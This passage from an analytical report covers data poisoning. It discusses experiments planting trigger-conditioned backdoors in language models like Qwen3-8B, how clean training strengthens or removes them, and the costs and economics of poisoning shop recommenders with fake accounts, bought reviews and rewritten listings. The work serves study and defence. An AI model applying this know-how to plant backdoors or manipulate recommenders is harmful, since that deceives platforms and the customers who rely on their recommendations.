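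The effect also appeared when the poisoned records didn't visibly contain the behaviour. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy, trained on those lists, still answered every question in English. After the researchers added 100,000 lists the original model had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

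Clarke and colleagues explain this with the two-feature ridge model described earlier. When trained on only the poisoned records, the model links the old-fashioned answers to the type of request, because that feature is larger than the name and lets the model fit the records with a smaller change to its weights. Ordinary questions don't ask for bird names, so the behaviour stays hidden until clean records shift the link to the name.

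The model also implies that clean data can't make up for too little poison. Even with unlimited clean data, the response to the trigger can't exceed

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + c}$$

where $n_p$ is again the number of poisoned records and $c$ the penalty on the trigger. With $c = 1{,}500$, as before, the limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned records, 25% for 500 and 6% for 100. In the experiment with number lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned records to learn the behaviour, even with 100,000 clean ones.

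An experiment with images shows more clearly that clean data can spread the effect of poison to new kinds of input. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then showed it 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The network then labelled almost all new patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, whether or not it also saw clean data. Without clean data, it labelled only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%.

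Only closely related clean data had a strong effect. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The choice of training algorithm also affected the results in ways the ridge model doesn't explain. The language experiments used only two small models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

A shop's real histories closely resemble fake ones, so they are the kind of clean data that could strengthen a backdoor. A platform that tested a suspicious batch of histories by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone would miss this effect, and might wrongly conclude that the batch was safe. Experiments that mix fake histories with real ones avoid this problem because their results already include any strengthening.

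Honest data weakens the backdoor if it contains the trigger. Suppose $m$ honest records include the trigger but not the planted behaviour. The limit then falls to

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p + m + c}$$

With 19 fake histories and 400 honest choices of the trigger item, the limit is at most 4.5%, the same as in the counting model for AlignPoison. Honest customers therefore help the model learn the false pair if they never choose the trigger, but weaken the pair if they do.

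### Whether later training removes the poison

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) define persistence as how well a poison survives further training and other changes. The results vary with what the model learns after it is poisoned.

In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean records reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. When Souly and colleagues resumed ordinary pretraining of Pythia, its backdoor weakened only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Training that contradicted the behaviour worked much faster. After GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to switch to German, training on 100 records of German questions with English answers cut the success rate below 30%.

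Clean training doesn't always undo poisoning. Hu and colleagues poisoned a 4-billion-parameter model during pretraining, then put it through three further stages of clean training. The model produced the planted command for 92.0% of triggered prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. They suggest that these stages taught the model to use tools without correcting what it had learned about the trigger.

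Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily write records that contradict it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, instead planted a second backdoor with a known trigger in Qwen3-8B. This erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. They then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, which removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. When an attacker had planted backdoors in groups, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

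### From language models to shops

Conditional promotion resembles these backdoors because a few examples can establish a link when there is little other evidence about it. BadRec's trigger phrase is the closest match. Genuine titles don't contain it, so the number of poisoned records needed might barely change even with millions more genuine customers.

When the trigger is a bestseller, as in AlignPoison, more customers means more people who choose the bestseller and then something other than the target. An attacker therefore has to outweigh a growing number of honest choices, which none of the language-model experiments required.

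But the target doesn't need a high probability to beat them. In the counting example, 4.5% was enough to put the target on the list, whereas an attack that made a language model give the planted answer 4.5% of the time would usually count as a failure. Hu and colleagues' figures for 32 attempts are more comparable to results for a recommendation list, since in both cases one success among many chances is enough.

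The table shows how far a fixed count and a fixed share diverge as a platform grows. The fourth column applies the Llama formula, assuming one fine-tuning record per user. Its last two values go beyond the tested range of 100,000 records. The fifth column uses the counting model with an unchanged catalogue. It assumes that six honest customers make the tenth most common choice after the trigger when the platform has 10,000 users, and that this number grows in proportion to the number of users.

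| Users | 100 fakes as a share of users | Fakes in a 1% budget | Fakes needed, Llama formula | Fakes needed to enter the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 32 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 34 | 61 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 35 | 601 |
| 10 million | 0.001% | 100,000 | 36 | 6,001 |

A 1% budget on the largest platform would be nearly 2,800 times what the attacker needs if the language-model result applied fully to shops, and about 17 times under the counting model. An experiment on 10,000 users with a 1% budget can't distinguish these cases, because 100 fake users are more than enough in both.

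The difference also affects how many people each fake account reaches. Suppose 1% of users have just chosen the trigger, which is 100 people on the smallest platform and 100,000 on the largest. Under the counting model, each fake account reaches about 14 people on the smallest platform and 17 on the largest. If 36 fake accounts were enough on the largest platform, each would reach about 2,800.

If the catalogue grows along with the number of users and each item keeps the same number of customers, seven fakes are enough at every size, but the item's audience also stays at 100 people. An attacker gains most from growth when a trigger reaches many more people and the amount of competing evidence doesn't increase, as might happen with an unusual phrase in item titles.

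In the ridge model, a single fake record closes half the gap when promoting a new item to everyone on an ID-based recommender, however large the platform is. On a text-based one, doing the same for an item with average leverage took about 390 fakes in the earlier example, which had 100,000 records. If each user supplies ten records, that example has 10,000 users, and a platform with 10 million users would require 390,000 fakes. Growth therefore protects ordinary descriptions on the text-based recommender, but not new items on the ID-based one. It also doesn't protect a description with a phrase that no other seller uses, because honest records contain almost no information about that phrase.

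Experiments on recommenders haven't yet separated the effect of the number of fake histories from the effect of their share of the training data. AlignPoison's budgets of 0.5% and 1% changed both, because the honest data stayed the same. Researchers could instead keep 50 fake histories and train on a tenth, a third and all of the honest ones. They would also need to report how often the trigger and the target appear in each version, since this could matter much more than the total number of histories.

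Frequent retraining gives a platform more chances to remove poison than the developer of a language model usually has, but the result depends on the data used for retraining. If the platform trains a new model on its full log each time, every version learns from the fake histories again. If it updates the old model using only recent interactions, honest customers who choose the trigger and then other items gradually contradict the false pair, much as the English answers did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacker would then have to keep adding fake histories, unless the promotion had already attracted enough real buyers to sustain the link.

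## What attacks cost on real platforms

How many fake histories an attacker can afford depends on what each account has to do. An account that only has to click costs a few cents, while one that has to buy something can cost nearly as much as the product.

### Accounts for twelve cents

Many platforms check new accounts by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors use farms of SIM cards to receive these codes and sell them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost an average of 12 US cents for Amazon, 11 for TikTok and 8 for Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops.

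Prices vary far more between countries than between these platforms. The average was 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, but 4.93 dollars in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face stricter identity checks. Some codes also fail. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another, largely because platforms now block virtual phone numbers. If buyers pay for failures too, a 21% success rate raises a 12-cent price to 57 cents per successful attempt.

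These prices cover only the phone check. An attacker also needs internet addresses that the platform hasn't banned and activity that looks genuine. The price of that activity varies by type. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought either 90,000 views or 200 comments on a typical social media post, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement every year to test social media platforms, found in its sixth test that services selling it were still widely available.

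### Purchases at nearly the price of the product

Fake customers cost much more when a shop's recommender learns from purchases. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and give it five stars. It found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020, averaging 16,000 members each. Sellers refunded the purchase once the review appeared, and for about 15% of products they also paid the reviewer an extra $6.24 on average.

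These reviewers would make more convincing fake users than the invented accounts in most experiments. Sellers want people with American accounts and a record of past reviews, and the reviewers find the product through Amazon's search. Amazon therefore records a search, a click and a purchase by what looks like an ordinary customer.

He and colleagues calculate the seller's cost for one review as

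$$\text{cost} = MC + P\,(\tau + f + c) + \text{extra payment}$$

Here $P$ is the product's price and $MC$ is what it costs to make. The other terms are sales tax ($\tau$, about 6.6%), the PayPal fee ($f$, 2.9%) and Amazon's commission ($c$, usually 8% or 15%). For a 25-dollar product that costs 15 dollars to make, with an 8% commission and no extra payment, one review costs about 19.40 dollars. The seller earns 8 dollars on an ordinary sale, so the review breaks even if it brings in 2.4 more ordinary sales.

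Fake reviews are cheaper when there is no product to refund. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores*, a 2019 study, found exchange sites that typically paid between $0.20 and $1.50 per review.

The Amazon reviews increased sales. Average weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20 after recruitment began, although this includes the reviewers' own purchases, and many sellers also cut prices or advertised more. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time, and so gained few reviews, with similar products promoted at other times. The reviews lowered the logarithm of a product's sales rank by 0.375, which makes the rank number about 31% lower (better) than it would have been without them. The paper's figure of 45.5% is the same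 gap as a share of the lower number.

This is good evidence that buying reviews works, but it doesn't show that the purchases changed Amazon's recommendations. Customers respond to ratings directly, and the products also moved up in search results.

Real campaigns appear to be small. The products received about six reviews a week before recruitment and roughly twice as many once it began. The average campaign lasted 23 days, which suggests about 20 extra reviews, some of them genuine, at a cost of up to 390 dollars. AlignPoison may have used about as many fake histories per target on its industrial data, but its attackers wrote each history in full. A seller who pays a reviewer has little control over what that person has already bought.

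The reviewers' other purchases can also expose the scheme. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* that products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers, because the sellers recruit from the same small pool. A classifier that used only these connections scored 0.890 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, compared with 0.857 for one that used the review text and 0.932 for one that used all the available evidence. In a recommender, the shared reviewers would link the target to other products advertised in the same groups, which helps the seller less than a link to a bestseller would.

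### What platforms remove

Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, using signals such as sign-in activity and links between accounts. For 2025, Amazon gives only "hundreds of millions". Neither figure shows how many fake reviews got through.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, but half of those deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared. By then, a recommender retrained weekly would have trained on the purchase behind a typical deleted review about seven times. Even after the review is deleted, the purchase may remain in the training data.

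*Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*, a 2021 study of one such service, found that Amazon had delisted only 0.1% of about 16,000 products whose sellers were soliciting reviews. Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only*, written for a Canadian campaign group, that the market for these reviews still exists. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a business interest in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding.

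In the first half of 2025, TikTok Shop declined 1.4 million seller applications, removed more than 700,000 sellers and rejected over 70 million listings, Social Media Today reports. It also limits how many orders a new seller can take each day, according to MediaPost's *The Ins And Outs Of Brand IP Security, According To TikTok Shop*. This limit would slow an attacker who wanted to give a new product a burst of fake purchases.

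Modern Retail's *TikTok Shop outlines its safety playbook for Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (2025) reports that TikTok says it catches 99.5% of rule-breaking listings before customers see them. This is presumably a share of the violations TikTok found, since it can't count the ones it missed. TikTok removed 200,000 prohibited or restricted products after listing, about 0.3% of the combined total of these removals and its 70 million rejections.

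### Sellers and their own text

A seller can change a title without fake customers, but needs a seller account and wording that passes the platform's checks. Amazon verifies all new sellers and scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day for signs of abuse. Its public summary doesn't give the number of changes it blocks, or separate figures for keyword stuffing (filling a listing with search terms) or machine-written descriptions. TikTok's rejections mostly concerned counterfeit or unsafe goods. These figures are therefore of little use for estimating how often a platform would stop a text attack.

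Checking for machine-written text at this scale would be difficult. If only 1% of a billion daily changes were new descriptions, RewriteDetection's error rate of about 5% would produce 500,000 false alarms a day.

Some rules on wording are public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon Brand Stores face rejection over 'Prime Day' wording, even in images* that Amazon also rejects phrases such as "Hurry" and "Huge savings" in Brand Stores, the pages brands design on its site. Such rules protect customers from sales pressure, but they would do little to protect a recommender like Recformer, on which added praise lowered an item's exposure and the odd but harmless-looking phrase "Little Inhabitants" raised it.

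Review delays may be a better defence. Amazon can take three business days to review a Brand Store. At that pace, the roughly 87 queries per title that TextFooler made on one dataset would take 261 business days, or about a year. But Amazon may approve ordinary listing edits much faster, and a seller could first test wordings on a stand-in model, though that can backfire if its backbone differs from the platform's.

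### The recommenders in use

In their survey, Wang and colleagues name three commercial systems that use language models: ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They also describe a common design in which a language model encodes item text and a conventional recommender combines that encoding with collaborative signal. Google, Kuaishou and Meta add content to models that learn from behaviour in another way, by feeding semantic IDs into their ranking systems.

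OneRec-style systems also mix the two. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AlignPoison, describe them as combining users' histories with several kinds of content in a single generative model. Neither a text-only Recformer nor an ID-only SASRec closely resembles these systems. The examples don't show how common each design is across the industry, and a company can run several recommenders at once.

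Older commercial systems usually use one model to select candidates and another to rank them, so an attack has to get past both. A rewritten description might get a product through a text-based first stage but still be ranked low by a second stage that relies on purchases. Systems like OneRec replace the two stages with one model, which removes that obstacle.

Attackers also have less access to these systems than they do in some experiments. AlignPoison's attacker can test any history, but an ordinary customer sees recommendations only for their own account's history, so each test would require more activity and perhaps more accounts.

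### Pricing one campaign

LoRec tested the same bandwagon attack on text-based and ID-based versions of SASRec. On the video-game data, about 615 fake accounts got each of five obscure items recommended to an average of about 550 customers on the text version and 930 on the ID version.

The table combines these results with the prices above. The last two columns show the total cost divided by the number of customers reached, added up over the five items. A customer counts as reached if the item appears anywhere in their list, whether or not they look at it.

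| What each fake user requires | Price each (US dollars) | Total for 615 | Per customer reached, text | Per customer reached, IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification | 0.12 | 74 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Phone verification, 21% success | 0.57 | 351 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| A refunded purchase | 19.40 | 11,900 | 4.30 | 2.55 |

The first two rows assume that the recommender learns from clicks or views and that clicking and viewing are free. The last row assumes that each reviewer buys one of the five items, that every item has the same price and production cost as the 25-dollar example, and that the reviewers' existing histories work as well as the bandwagon profiles. All three assume that the platform detects nobody.

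Requiring a purchase raises the cost of an attack about 160-fold, while switching from IDs to text raises it 1.7-fold. The smaller difference is uncertain because the DP attack would have reached customers more cheaply on the text version. For a platform worried about fake users, which actions the recommender learns from could matter much more than whether it uses text or IDs.

The seller's likely profit differs just as much. At a profit of 8 dollars per sale, two extra sales would cover the 15 dollars of phone verifications spent on each item. Refunded purchases would cost about 2,400 dollars per item, which would take 298 extra sales to recover. To make that many sales, the seller would need more than half of the customers reached on the text version to buy the item, or about a third of those reached on the ID version. Few sellers would pay that for recommendations alone, although the same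 purchases also bring in reviews and a better search position.

Rewriting the description could replace the fake accounts only on the text version. A rewrite that gained the same exposure would be cheaper if it cost less than 15 dollars per item where clicks are enough, or less than 2,400 dollars where the platform requires purchases. TextSimu reached a larger share of users on MoRec than the fake accounts did here, though on different data. Making fake customers more expensive therefore protects an ID-based recommender more fully, because on a text-based one it also gives sellers more reason to manipulate their text.

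The cost of an attack also depends on the size of the platform. On a service with 100 million users, the 0.1% budget that the TextSimu paper considers impractical would cost about $12,000 in phone verifications or $1.9 million in refunded purchases. That view is reasonable for a large shop that learns from purchases, but less so for a video service that learns from views.

### Real incidents

Attackers also use fake orders against competitors. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a British seller who faced two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints. The researchers He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had argued that such attacks should be rare because the attacker has to pay full price for a rival's product, but an attacker who got a refund would recover much of that cost. The reported harm here came from Amazon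 blocking the seller's account, not from a change in its recommendations.

Neither this case nor the Facebook review market shows whether text-based or ID-based recommenders are easier to poison, because the reports omit which model processed the false data and how often it then recommended the product. The 2017 attack on YouTube included measurements of recommendations on a live site, but only for one system, which used no text. A direct comparison would require a platform to run both kinds of recommender during the same attack and publish how often each recommended the target. Companies often test two models on different groups of users, so some may already have the data.
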